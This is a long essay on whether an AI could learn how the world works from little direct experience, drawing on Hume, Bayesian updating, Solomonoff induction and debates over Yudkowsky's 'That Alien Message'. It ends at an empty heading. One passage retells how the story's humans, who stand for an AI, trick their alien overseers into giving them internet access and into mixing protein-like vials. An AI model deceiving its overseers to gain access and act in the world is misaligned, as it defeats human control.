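# Trial and Error, Innate Structure and the Sources of Knowledge: Can an AI Understand the World Without Extensive Experience of It?

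## Where a learner's knowledge can come from

A learner, whether a child, an animal or a computer program, can find out how the world works in several ways, some of which take far more effort than others. In trial and error, which often takes the most effort, the learner tries an action or a guess, observes the result and keeps what works. Researchers disagree about how much trial and error an artificial intelligence needs. Their disagreement grew out of a debate that dates back to antiquity, about how much of a mind's knowledge is innate and how much comes from experience.

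Suppose a capable AI runs in a sealed data centre, with no laboratory and no way to handle physical objects. Its operators ask what a newly made drug will do to the human liver, why an unfamiliar machine keeps stalling, or how buyers in a market that opened last month will react to a price rise. The AI could draw on five sources of knowledge.

### Five sources and what they cost

Some of what an AI knows may come from the way engineers built it. Innate structure is knowledge or learning machinery present before the individual learner has any experience. Animals get it from evolution, over a great many generations. In an AI, it consists of the program's layout and the rule by which the program adjusts itself, which take effort to design. Structure that suits one kind of problem can also mislead on another. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, points out that today's deep neural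 networks (programs made of many layers of adjustable numerical connections) start with virtually no information about their tasks and can do nothing useful until training has set the connections. So whatever information the sealed AI has about livers is almost certainly not innate.

A learner can get knowledge from the textbooks, trial reports, repair manuals and price histories that other people left behind. Those people spent money and years, and were sometimes injured, learning what a later reader can pick up with very little expense, time or risk. But these records are incomplete. Nobody has written up a drug that chemists first made last week, and people often leave out whatever failed or seemed too obvious to mention.

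The operators could also connect a live feed of the machine's sensor readings or the market's prices. Passive observation takes few resources and rarely hurts anyone, but the learner has to wait for informative events to happen. If the factory never runs the machine hot, the log won't contain a hot run, however long it is.

Interaction means that the learner's own actions affect what it observes next. On an AI's instructions, a laboratory might dose liver cells, a technician might swap a valve, or a broker might place small orders at different prices. The learner can then test directly for the fact it is missing. But interaction can be slow because cells take time to grow, expensive because technicians charge by the hour, and dangerous because a wrong dose in a later trial can injure a patient.

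The remaining source is thinking, which here means using what the learner already knows to derive consequences, look for contradictions or calculate from known laws. This uses computing time and electricity. People have long asked how much reasoning can add to knowledge without new observations, and the same question applies to what a learner can work out about a new drug.

### Plato, Locke, Leibniz and Hume

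In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, which appears in translation in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 3*, Meno asks how anyone can search for something they do not know, since they would not recognise it if they found it. Socrates replies that all learning is recollection of what the soul already has, and he tries to show this with a slave boy who has never studied geometry. The boy must find the side of a square with an area of eight square feet, twice that of a square with two-foot sides. He guesses four feet, which gives sixteen square feet, then three, which gives nine, and then admits that he does not know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals form a new square. It contains half of each original square, or two square feet from each of the four, which makes eight. The side the boy was looking for is therefore the diagonal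 of the original square.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* notes that sceptics have long suspected the boy got his answer from the questions. Even so, when he goes through trial and error, he rejects his two wrong guesses by counting, without having to find out how anything in the world behaves.

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the English philosopher John Locke asked readers in 1690 to suppose that the mind begins as "white paper, void of all characters". All its ideas then come from experience, which Locke divides into sensation, by which outside objects supply ideas, and reflection, by which the mind notices its own operations. The mind he describes has more built into it than its reputation suggests, because he takes for granted that it can already remember, compare, combine and abstract. He calls these powers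 "intrinsical and proper to itself".

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz replied to Locke in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written in 1704. He argued that to reflect is to attend to what is already within us, so Locke, by counting reflection as a source of ideas, had conceded that something was there. Leibniz compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins mark out the figure of Hercules. A sculptor still has to work to expose the figure, but the block favours that shape over others. Leibniz also argued that no number of instances can establish that a thing must be so. The Greeks and Romans always saw day turn to night within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to expect the same near the North Pole.

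In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), David Hume drew the distinction that matters most for the sealed AI. He separated relations of ideas, such as the truths of geometry, from matters of fact, which can be denied without contradiction. He argued that we can discover relations of ideas by thought alone but need experience to learn matters of fact. In his example, Adam, with perfect reason but no prior experience, could not have told from the look of water that it would drown him.

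Hume then asked what justifies conclusions about cases we have not observed. Henderson sets out his argument in *The Problem of Induction*. If we infer that the next loaf of bread will nourish us because past loaves of that kind did, we assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot prove this assumption, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because any argument from past uniformity to future uniformity already assumes it. So no finite run of observations logically guarantees what the next one will be. Hume's explanation was that we make such inferences by custom, a kind of instinct.

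Hume's argument limits AI less than it may seem to. Unlike Adam, the sealed AI can draw on records of thousands of other drugs, and Hume never denied that people successfully infer from one case to similar ones. His argument does imply that data alone never single out a prediction, so any learner that predicts anything has added something of its own.

### What nativists and empiricists still disagree about

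Nativists hold that much of the mind's structure is innate, and empiricists attribute more of it to experience, but both sides of the modern debate accept that some of it is innate. Margolis and Laurence, in *In Defense of Nativism*, observe that something has to explain why people learn about their surroundings and rocks do not. They quote the empiricist philosopher W. V. Quine, who wrote that even the behaviourist (a psychologist who explains conduct by histories of reward and punishment) is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". The nativist linguist Noam Chomsky wrote in 1975 that "no rational person denies" innate structure. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, uses that passage against critics who think any built-in bias refutes empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories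 of Cognition* gives the example that babies are born ready to suck for milk, which every school of psychology can accept.

Empiricists and nativists disagree about what kind of innate structure learners have, and how much. On Margolis and Laurence's account, empiricists posit a few general-purpose learning systems that work the same way on language, objects and faces, and they expect any specialised system to develop from those. Nativists posit many systems, a good number of them specialised from the start. Intermediate positions are possible, and a theorist can be a nativist about language and an empiricist about cooking.

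The same question now arises for machines. Marcus (2018), a nativist, stresses in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* that a significant part of what is innate may be learning mechanisms, and asks whether AI systems also need a large stock of them. Buckner argues in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that the achievements of deep learning vindicate a moderate empiricism. Rothschild's reading seems the most careful of these. On his account, one gradual, error-correcting training method now works across vision, language and games, which removes the old argument that no general learner could be powerful enough. This success does not show that the method works without built-in help, and it leaves open how much specialised structure humans have. King goes further and doubts that language models bear on human learning at all, since they learn from far more text than people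 do and without any senses. That objection matters for psychology, but much less to an engineer who wants to know what a machine requires.

### A child, a robot and a tub of water

One example helps distinguish the basic terms. A child with a bath and a robot with an arm, a camera and a tank of water each have to learn which objects float. Each is considering two hypotheses. The weight hypothesis is that heavy things sink, and the density hypothesis is that things sink if they weigh more than an equal volume of water. Both learners have seen corks float and bricks sink, which fits either hypothesis.

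A prior is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data in question. Say the child gives the density hypothesis 10% and the weight hypothesis 90%, while the robot gives them 50% each. Both allow a one-in-ten chance of misjudging any outcome because of splashing. Now a big log goes in and appears to float. The density hypothesis gave that result a probability of 0.9 and the weight hypothesis 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

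new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = old odds × 9

One log moves the child's odds on density from 1:9 to 1:1, and the robot's from 1:1 to 9:1. The child needs a second log, with an independent chance of error, to reach the 90% confidence that the robot has after one. A child who initially gave density zero probability would never reach that confidence, because nine times zero is zero.

Sample efficiency is how little data, or how few tries, a learner needs to reach a given level of skill or accuracy. On this question, the robot needs half as many logs as the child only because of its prior, and in a world where heavy things sank, the child would have had the advantage. Corks and bricks don't help either learner choose between the hypotheses, because both hypotheses predict the same result. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a thousand more corks wouldn't change the odds. This problem is called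 underdetermination, which means that the available data fit incompatible hypotheses equally well.

Hume wondered why a hundred similar cases should persuade anyone more than a single case does. Bayes' rule partly explains this, since each informative case multiplies the odds of a hypothesis again, but someone must first supply the prior and the probability of each case under the competing hypotheses.

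Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. An explicit prior is one form of it. Rothschild describes another, the design of a convolutional network, which makes the network process every small patch of an image in the same way. If the robot uses such a network to process its camera images, it can apply much of what it learned from a cork at the left edge of the tank to a cork at the right. The network's designers don't have to list hypotheses for this, as the builder of a Bayesian model must.

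Passive data are observations or records that the learner had no part in choosing. A child who watches a river gets a lopsided sample, because whatever sank upstream never drifts past. A robot that reads a thousand reports of bath-time experiments is also working from passive data, even though the people in the reports chose what to drop. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as in an experiment, instead of waiting for it to vary. The robot drops a ball of clay, which sinks, then presses the same clay into a bowl, which floats. The weight has stayed the same, so weight alone cannot be the explanation. (Whether a learner could have got as much by watching is a problem for the theory of causal inference.)

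In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward signal and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. The robot might score a point whenever the object it picks is still afloat after a minute, with nobody telling it which object to pick. It may become excellent at choosing corks and never try a log, because corks already earn points. It can therefore succeed at the task without understanding why objects float.

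### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that an AI can understand the world without much experience might mean that it needs no data, that it needs little data, or that it needs no data it gathered itself. People switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The claim that a learner can know things without data is plausible for the slave boy's geometry, but Hume's argument is a strong objection to it for drugs, machines and tubs of water. An AI that has read a library isn't an example of such a learner, because the text it read is data.

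The claim that a learner needs little data is about sample efficiency, and Hume's argument doesn't refute it. One log was enough for the robot because it started with a well-placed prior, so anyone who claims that little data is enough has to explain where good priors come from.

Whether a learner must gather its own data is a separate question from how much data it needs. Language models are programs that learn to predict text, and one trained only on text uses a huge amount of data without trying anything in the world itself. King, drawing on earlier work, puts a child's exposure at about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year and a language model's training text at around 300 billion, equivalent to 30,000 years of childhood. Later models have used even more. The child in the bath is the opposite case, learning from a handful of splashes that it made itself.

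How little experience an AI needs also depends on where the counting starts. Suppose the sealed AI correctly predicts a drug's effect from a single laboratory test. The test itself is very little experience, but the AI also trained on pharmacology that took generations of work to produce. The operators will care only about the test, because that is all they pay for. Anyone asking whether reasoning can replace experience should also count the work behind the training.

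There are four competing views of where a learner's knowledge can come from. The first is that a strong enough reasoner can learn so much from each observation that it needs very few. The second is that knowledge comes only from trying things in the world and seeing what happens. Rothschild quotes a remark close in spirit to this view from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning: "Squirrels don't go to school." The third, nativism about machines, is that a learner must start with a good deal of built-in structure before either data or trial and error can teach it much. The fourth is that a new learner can skip most trial and error by learning from the records other people made of theirs.

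## The view that a strong enough reasoner needs very little data

The best-known case for this view is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the story, a world of very clever people has to work out an unfamiliar physics from a handful of pictures. The people represent an AI, and the slow-witted beings who send the pictures represent us.

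### The message in the stars

The average person in the story has an IQ of 140 on our scale, and one in a thousand could do what Einstein did. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second. Astronomers record the changes as ones and zeros. The bits fall into groups of 32, and the sequence roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, so people lay it out as a grid 512 groups wide. The flickering stops after 256 rows, a total of 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, received over a month and a half.

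Nothing more comes for ten years, while physicists and cryptographers look for rules that would compress the grid. Two theories survive: that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to fixed rules about their neighbours. People guard against theories that merely fit what everyone has already seen by showing talented students only the first 32 rows and checking how well the students' models predict the other 224. Then a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the leading automata would produce. The third grid shows how the movements change over time and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

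Yudkowsky argues that Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently, and that a human civilisation with ten years to think about each picture would learn far more from it than anyone learns from watching an apple fall. The ideas don't have to come from observation either, because mathematicians often invent them in advance, as Bernhard Riemann did with the curved geometry that Einstein later needed.

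Yudkowsky then makes his most quoted claim, which concerns general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time. He imagines a Bayesian superintelligence, a reasoner far beyond any human that revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, connected to a webcam. By the third frame of a falling apple, he writes, it would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though it might still consider Newton's mechanics more likely. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

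The less-discussed end of the story complicates its moral. Once the humans have most of the physics, they persuade the aliens to give them internet access, read the aliens' scientific papers and trick someone into mixing vials of something like protein. Yudkowsky writes that the humans learned far more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. Passive observation gave the humans the basic physics, but they needed the aliens' records and their own actions to use it.

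### What a bit of evidence can do

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from finite data. On average, one more bit cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose every surviving hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next bit, and the hypotheses that predict a 1 hold a share q of the probability. With probability q the bit is a 1, which eliminates the other hypotheses and their share of 1 − q. With probability 1 − q the bit is a 0, which eliminates a share of q. The expected loss is therefore

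q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

The expected loss is largest when q is one half, where it is also one half. A surprising bit can eliminate much more than that, but surprises are rare. When q is 0.99, the expected loss is only about 2%, so the learner gains almost nothing from a bit it was already sure of. For the same reason, a repetitive message carries less information than its length suggests.

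Ten bits of evidence, each ruling out half of the remaining possibilities, reduce 1,024 equally likely hypotheses to one, and twenty bits do the same for about a million. The half-megabyte grid could in principle single out one hypothesis from 2 to the power of 4,194,304. If the basic laws of physics fit into a few thousand bits, as some of Yudkowsky's defenders estimate, the grid seems to contain far more evidence than is needed to identify them.

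A learner also needs to know which hypotheses to start with and how much weight to give each one. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in the 1960s, and Yudkowsky uses it as his standard of perfect efficiency. In Solomonoff induction, every computer program that prints a string of bits counts as a hypothesis about what the learner will observe. A program n bits long gets a starting weight of 2^−n, so each additional bit halves its weight. (No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.) The learner discards every program whose output contradicts the data and predicts with the rest, in proportion to their weights. If a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both fit the data so far, the shorter one has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one.

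Such a learner makes few mistakes if the world is simple. Suppose a program K bits long generates the observations. It starts with a weight of 2^−K. Each time the learner gave the actual next bit a probability p, Bayes' rule multiplies the true program's weight by 1/p. That weight can never rise above 1, so the product of these factors is at most 2^K. Whenever the learner gave the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the factor is at least 2, so this can happen at most K times, however long the learner watches. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the learner guesses wrongly at most 1,000 times. Solomonoff proved a similar result for worlds with some randomness. The squared gap between the learner's probability and the true one, summed over all steps, has an expected total of at most about 0.35 × K, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities.

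This theorem is the best reason to take Yudkowsky's view seriously, because it shows that a general learner with no knowledge of any particular subject can, in principle, learn from very little data. But nobody can build this learner. It would have to run every program to find out which ones fit the data, and some run for ever without printing another bit, which no general method can detect in advance. Real systems can only approximate Solomonoff induction, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to an approximation.

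A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters over a billion observations but can matter a great deal over three. General relativity is a short program with a large weight in a language that has curved geometry built in, but it may start out millions of times less likely in a language that doesn't.

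For the operators of the sealed data centre, the theorem's most important limit is that it covers only errors of prediction, not ignorance of things the learner never observes. Suppose an AI perfectly predicts the temperature log of the factory machine that never runs hot. Two programs may match every entry in the log but give completely different predictions for a hot run. The AI will prefer the shorter program, which may be wrong about a hot run, but this will never count as an error as long as the machine stays cool. The theorem also doesn't limit when the errors occur, so if somebody does run the machine hot, the AI may make many of its K mistakes then.

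### Three frames of a falling apple

The apple is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a camera records its height at three moments a tenth of a second apart, as 2.000, 1.951 and 1.804 metres. Its average speed is 0.49 metres per second over the first interval and 1.47 over the second. Dividing the change in speed by the time between frames, t, gives the acceleration:

(y3 − 2·y2 + y1) ÷ t² = (1.804 − 3.902 + 2.000) ÷ 0.01 = −9.8 metres per second squared

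Three heights are enough to calculate this number but not to test whether the acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three heights measured at equal time intervals. A fourth frame could provide a test, since the next height must be 1.559 metres if the acceleration is constant.

An acceleration estimate from a real webcam would also be imprecise. At 30 frames a second, errors of a millimetre in each height could shift the result by as much as 3.6 metres per second squared, over a third of the true value. Images also don't come with a scale, and a learner that knows neither the size of an apple nor the camera's frame rate can only measure the apple's acceleration in pixels per frame squared.

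Suppose the learner still works out the apple's exact acceleration from the three frames. In Newton's theory, that acceleration is GM/R², where G is a constant for the strength of gravity, M is the planet's mass and R is the distance to the planet's centre. The learner knows the value of GM/R² but not the values of G, M or R. A planet with four times the mass and twice the radius would give the same acceleration at its surface. The learner also has no evidence that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because the apple's distance from the Earth's centre barely changes as it falls. The three frames would look the same inside a rocket accelerating through empty space at 9.8 metres per second squared, with no gravity at all.

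General relativity changes Newton's prediction for the falling apple by less than one part in a billion. Over three webcam frames, an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres, and the two predictions differ by less than the width of an atom. A webcam can't detect a difference that small, so the frames don't change the learner's prior odds between the two theories.

### titotal's objections and the replies

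In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the apple passage line by line. He read it as a claim about deduction, in which the superintelligence would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list of hypotheses after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass.

He agrees that the first few frames teach a great deal. From two pictures of a slightly rotated apple, a reasoner could notice that points near the middle have moved further than points near the edge, and that patterns have vanished on one side while new ones have appeared on the other. These changes suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame provides information about acceleration. After that the returns diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 adds hardly anything to the first 2,000. A large amount of data is also of little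 use if it contains the wrong information, as in titotal's example of a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on.

His best argument is that the video doesn't show all masses attracting each other, as Newton's law says they do. The two apples fall side by side without visibly drawing together. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, titotal puts the attraction at about 2 trillionths of a newton. He then makes a mistake converting this force to an acceleration, and concludes that the apples would move a tenth of a nanometre in ten seconds and take five days to collide. The correct figures are about 1.3 nanometres and 30 hours, but a webcam still couldn't detect the attraction, since even a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times harder.

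So a reasoner that knows nothing about the Earth should take the video as evidence against Newton's law. To keep the law, it would have to suppose that an object out of view is some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away. It is simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that objects just accelerate downwards.

Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798. As titotal describes it, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a torsion balance (a rod on a wire that twists under very small forces) and an enclosure to keep out draughts. These conditions don't arise by accident. Evidence that distinguishes Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's is even harder to get. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The excess is usually given as 43 arcseconds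 a century (titotal has 38), or about a hundredth of a degree, and astronomers needed very precise telescope records to find it. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers had to photograph an eclipse to see it.

titotal also played a trick on his readers. He asked them to study a picture of an apple and a picture of grass and think about how one might get general relativity out of them, and later revealed that both were computer graphics. The software contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

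Defenders of the passage reply that Yudkowsky said only that general relativity would be under consideration after three frames, not that it would be confirmed. He also allowed that Newtonian mechanics might seem more likely at that point. titotal anticipated this reply and answers that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations without having deduced anything.

For an ideal Solomonoff learner the weaker claim is trivial, since every computable hypothesis has some weight before the first frame arrives. For a reasoner that could physically exist, the claim means that general relativity would occur to it and seem worth keeping, which depends on how simple the theory looks. Some defenders argue that Einstein's equations are very short for anyone fluent in curved geometry, and that people rank Newton's theory first out of habit. They add that the theory that takes the least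 computation to run need not be the shortest to state. Critics respond that Einstein had reasons to want curved spacetime, chiefly the need to reconcile gravity with what physicists knew about light, and that someone with three pictures of an apple has none of those reasons. This dispute is again about which programming language to use when measuring simplicity, and nothing in the video can settle it.

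A program that reproduces the video has to describe the camera, the lighting and the apple as well as the laws of physics, so it needs more than the few thousand bits for the laws alone. Defenders have guessed that all of this might fit into about a megabyte, and a few frames could contain that much data, but nobody has calculated the total. A Solomonoff learner might also settle on stranger laws than Newton's if those laws made the camera easier to describe.

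titotal is right about confirmation, and confirmation is what the operators of the sealed AI would be paying for. If they ask what a new drug does to the liver, it's not much help to hear that the right answer is somewhere on the AI's list. The list still has some value, because a reasoner that already has general relativity in mind knows to ask for Mercury's orbit, and can skip a great many measurements that would tell it nothing. titotal himself thinks that an AI with the same experimental results as human physicists could have found the laws far faster than they did. He denies that it could have done so without the experiments.

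### What Einstein had to work with

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, still uses Einstein to argue that a good enough thinker needs few experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on MIRI's website If Anyone Builds It, lists ways a fast thinker could get by with fewer experiments and uses general relativity as its case study. MIRI says it took eight years before anyone tested the theory on new data, by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse, but the gap was three and a half years, from the final equations in November 1915 to the eclipse of 29 May 1919. MIRI argues that careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already gave the right figure for the precession of Mercury's orbit. It thinks scientists insist on new observations because people are prone to hindsight bias and cheating, and that good reasoning doesn't require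 them.

Bayes' rule supports MIRI's view here. Before Einstein, astronomers blamed Mercury's odd motion on an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. Suppose such a planet could have produced any shift from 0 to 100 arcseconds a century with equal probability, and astronomers could measure the shift to the nearest arcsecond. General relativity has no parameter to adjust and predicts the measured value, 43. This single measurement then favours general relativity over Vulcan by about 100 to 1, whether astronomers took it before or after Einstein wrote down his equations.

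In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind asks whether a large language model (LLM) with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity. His history of the evidence suggests that Einstein had a lot of data to draw on. By 1915 physicists had Maxwell's equations, which summed up decades of work on electricity and magnetism. Michelson and Morley had tried to detect the Earth's motion through the medium thought to carry light and found nothing. Newton had checked with pendulums that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass, to about one part in a thousand. Laplace improved this to one part in ten million and Eötvös to one part in a billion. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match the predictions of Newton's theory.

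Einstein carried out none of these experiments and needed hardly any data of his own, but he drew on two centuries of careful measurements by other people, many made with the kind of purpose-built apparatus that titotal has in mind. He is therefore a much weaker precedent for the apple and the webcam than he first appears, and a better one for the sealed AI, which also has a library.

One episode in Zahavy's history does support Yudkowsky. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered a left-hand side for the equations that was nearly identical to the modern one. They rejected it because Grossmann wrongly concluded that it didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The mistake came from an assumption they had made about static gravitational fields. Einstein spent the next two years on a worse theory, then corrected himself in four papers in November 1915, accounting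 for Mercury's orbit on the 18th and publishing the final equations on the 25th. Finding the mistake required no new experiment, so a better reasoner could probably have had the theory in 1913 from the same evidence.

Zahavy draws a different lesson, using a classification by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction is working out what follows from given rules, induction is generalising from many cases, and abduction is inventing an explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy thinks that language models are good at induction and getting good at deduction. He even finds it plausible that a current model, given Einstein's starting assumptions, could derive general relativity and catch the mistake of 1913, but he denies that it could come up with those assumptions. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have found almost no errors in Newton's theory to reduce, and would have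 explained the one anomaly with a hidden planet, as astronomers did.

According to Zahavy, Einstein reached his key assumption by imagining a bodily experience. A physicist in a closed box accelerating through space would see objects drop to the floor exactly as they do on Earth. The same ambiguity makes the falling apple poor evidence, since the frames fit a rocket as well as a planet. Einstein turned this ambiguity into the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy believes Einstein could do this because he knew what falling and being pushed feel like, and that language models lack this knowledge. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* adds that Zahavy thinks language models can do ordinary abduction, such as a doctor's choice among known diseases. To supply the missing knowledge, he proposes simulated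 worlds in which an AI can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable and seeing what happens.

If Zahavy is right about the role of bodily experience, Einstein had plenty of data from a lifetime of riding lifts and trams and climbing stairs. But the paper argues for this without testing it, and the history it recounts weakens part of the argument, because Einstein did have error signals. Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance, which clashed with the field theories of electromagnetism, and Zahavy concedes that an AI could notice the clash. Einstein also gave up his 1913 theory partly because it got Mercury's orbit wrong. And people can describe the experience of falling, as Einstein did, so it isn't obvious why a reader could never use the description.

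Recent results in mathematics also make it hard to defend a general claim that AI models can't invent. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* on a feature in *Nature*, notes that in May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, called this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions and didn't simply search by brute force. He added that it had combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Zahavy confines his proposal to the physical sciences, so the result doesn't refute it, but it shows a model going beyond the deduction he credits models with.

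### Language models that have read only old books

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing this by training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity. Several groups have now trained models on text from before a cut-off date, though not all of them were testing for general relativity.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closest to Hassabis's test. As 张 reports, he trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described phenomena to it such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. On the photoelectric effect, it once answered that light breaks up into a multitude of independent pulses,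 which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually produced plausible-sounding physics in the style of its sources and showed no sign of having grasped how the phenomena were connected. It got no further with relativity, even though Hla had given it the lift thought experiment, the idea that Zahavy considers the hard part.

The largest of these models that has a detailed public report is talkie, which has 13 billion adjustable connections. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 and describe it in *Introducing talkie*. They haven't reported a test on relativity, but they did test their old-text models on the programming language Python, which is equally foreign to 1930. The models were given a few example programs and then 100 attempts at each new problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web.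 All their correct programs were either single simple lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results have improved slowly as the models have grown.

Keeping later information out of such a model is surprisingly hard. Scanned books come with modern introductions and wrong dates, and talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to prevent this. They removed library stamps and web addresses from their 54 billion tokens of text, and when they taught the model to answer questions, they drew every answer from documents written before the cut-off. They then measured how well the model predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical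 events. It predicted events after 1913 less well than earlier ones, as it should, while a modern model's results changed little across the years. Even so, they say that eliminating leaks completely remains difficult. If one of these models ever produces the theory of relativity, people will first have to rule out that the theory was in its training data.

Leaks are less of a worry when these models fail, since a leak could only have helped them. But a failure to discover general relativity, for example, would be little evidence about what a strong reasoner could do, because these models are weak. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine-scanned text was only 30% as efficient as training on text that people had transcribed, and that simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The 1913 model scored 43% on a set of easy school science questions, while a modern model little more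 than half its size scored 77%. Royal Society papers make up just 0.13% of the 1913 model's training text, though that text also includes scientific books.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a still smaller model, with 110 million connections, whose training text placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced statements about the Earth moving. The paper attributes these to chance recombinations of the training text, and doesn't claim that the model could reason its way to a Sun-centred system. Further training on Earth-centred astronomy made such statements rarer.

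Another experiment avoided the problem of old books by using simulated data. Mullainathan and his colleagues gave a model many simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. According to 张, the model learned something from the orbits but came up with a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. Zahavy cites related work by the same group as evidence that models can fit the data and still miss the underlying structure. The model had plenty of data but no preference for short programs comparable to a Solomonoff learner's. A Solomonoff learner would have avoided the model's mistake, because a single law for all the systems makes a much shorter program than a separate law for each.

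## The view that knowledge comes only from trying things in the world

The philosopher Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument that no number of past cases can prove a general law, and concluded that science doesn't need such proofs. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he described a cycle in which a scientist guesses at a law, derives a prediction from it and looks for a result that would contradict the prediction. For example, a single black swan would disprove the law that all swans are white. A guess that survives hard tests is worth keeping for now, though it may fail a later one.

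Popper also thought that nobody can start by just observing. He used to tell students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they had observed. They would ask what they were supposed to observe. A learner needs a problem or a guess before it can tell which observations matter.

Popper's account requires guesses to be tested, but whoever makes a guess doesn't have to gather the evidence. Einstein's 1913 theory failed to match measurements of Mercury that astronomers had made long before. So Popper's account is weaker support than it might seem for the idea that an AI must do its own experiments.

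### Campbell's substitutes for direct trial

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell extended trial and error well beyond science. He argued that every real gain in knowledge, including an animal species' gradual fit to its surroundings, comes from "blind variation and selective retention". This process needs a way to produce variants, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, notes that this closely matches what Popper was writing at nearly the same time.

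Much of the argument about Campbell's theory has been over the word "blind". Simonton once took it to mean "random" and now considers that a mistake. A ship's radar sweeps the horizon steadily, not randomly, but the sweep is blind because nobody knows beforehand which direction the iceberg is in. Campbell later tried "unjustified" instead, meaning that the learner doesn't yet have good reason to expect a particular variant to work.

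In a 1974 essay on what he called evolutionary epistemology, Campbell explained why people seldom find their way by bumping into things. He described a nested hierarchy of substitutes for direct trial. At the bottom, a single-celled animal swims until it hits something, then turns and tries another direction. An animal with eyes can look for a gap instead of colliding with things to find one. A person with a good memory can try out routes in thought and drop the ones that would fail. Popper said that people can let their theories die in their place. Further up, people watch each other, talk, and keep records, so thousands can learn from one person's accident.

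On Campbell's account, each substitute came from earlier trial and error. Animals whose eyes misled them about gaps tended to die, and the survivors passed on eyes that were mostly right. Each substitute also works by trial and error, as when a thinker considers several routes before finding one that works. Each can fail where conditions differ from those of the earlier trials, which is why birds fly into windows. A pharmacology textbook in the sealed data centre is one such substitute, and the AI can rely on it as long as the new drug behaves like the drugs known when it was written.

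The hierarchy makes Campbell's thesis hard to refute, because he can trace any apparent exception to some earlier trial. It also means a learner can know a lot without having tried much itself.

### The era of experience

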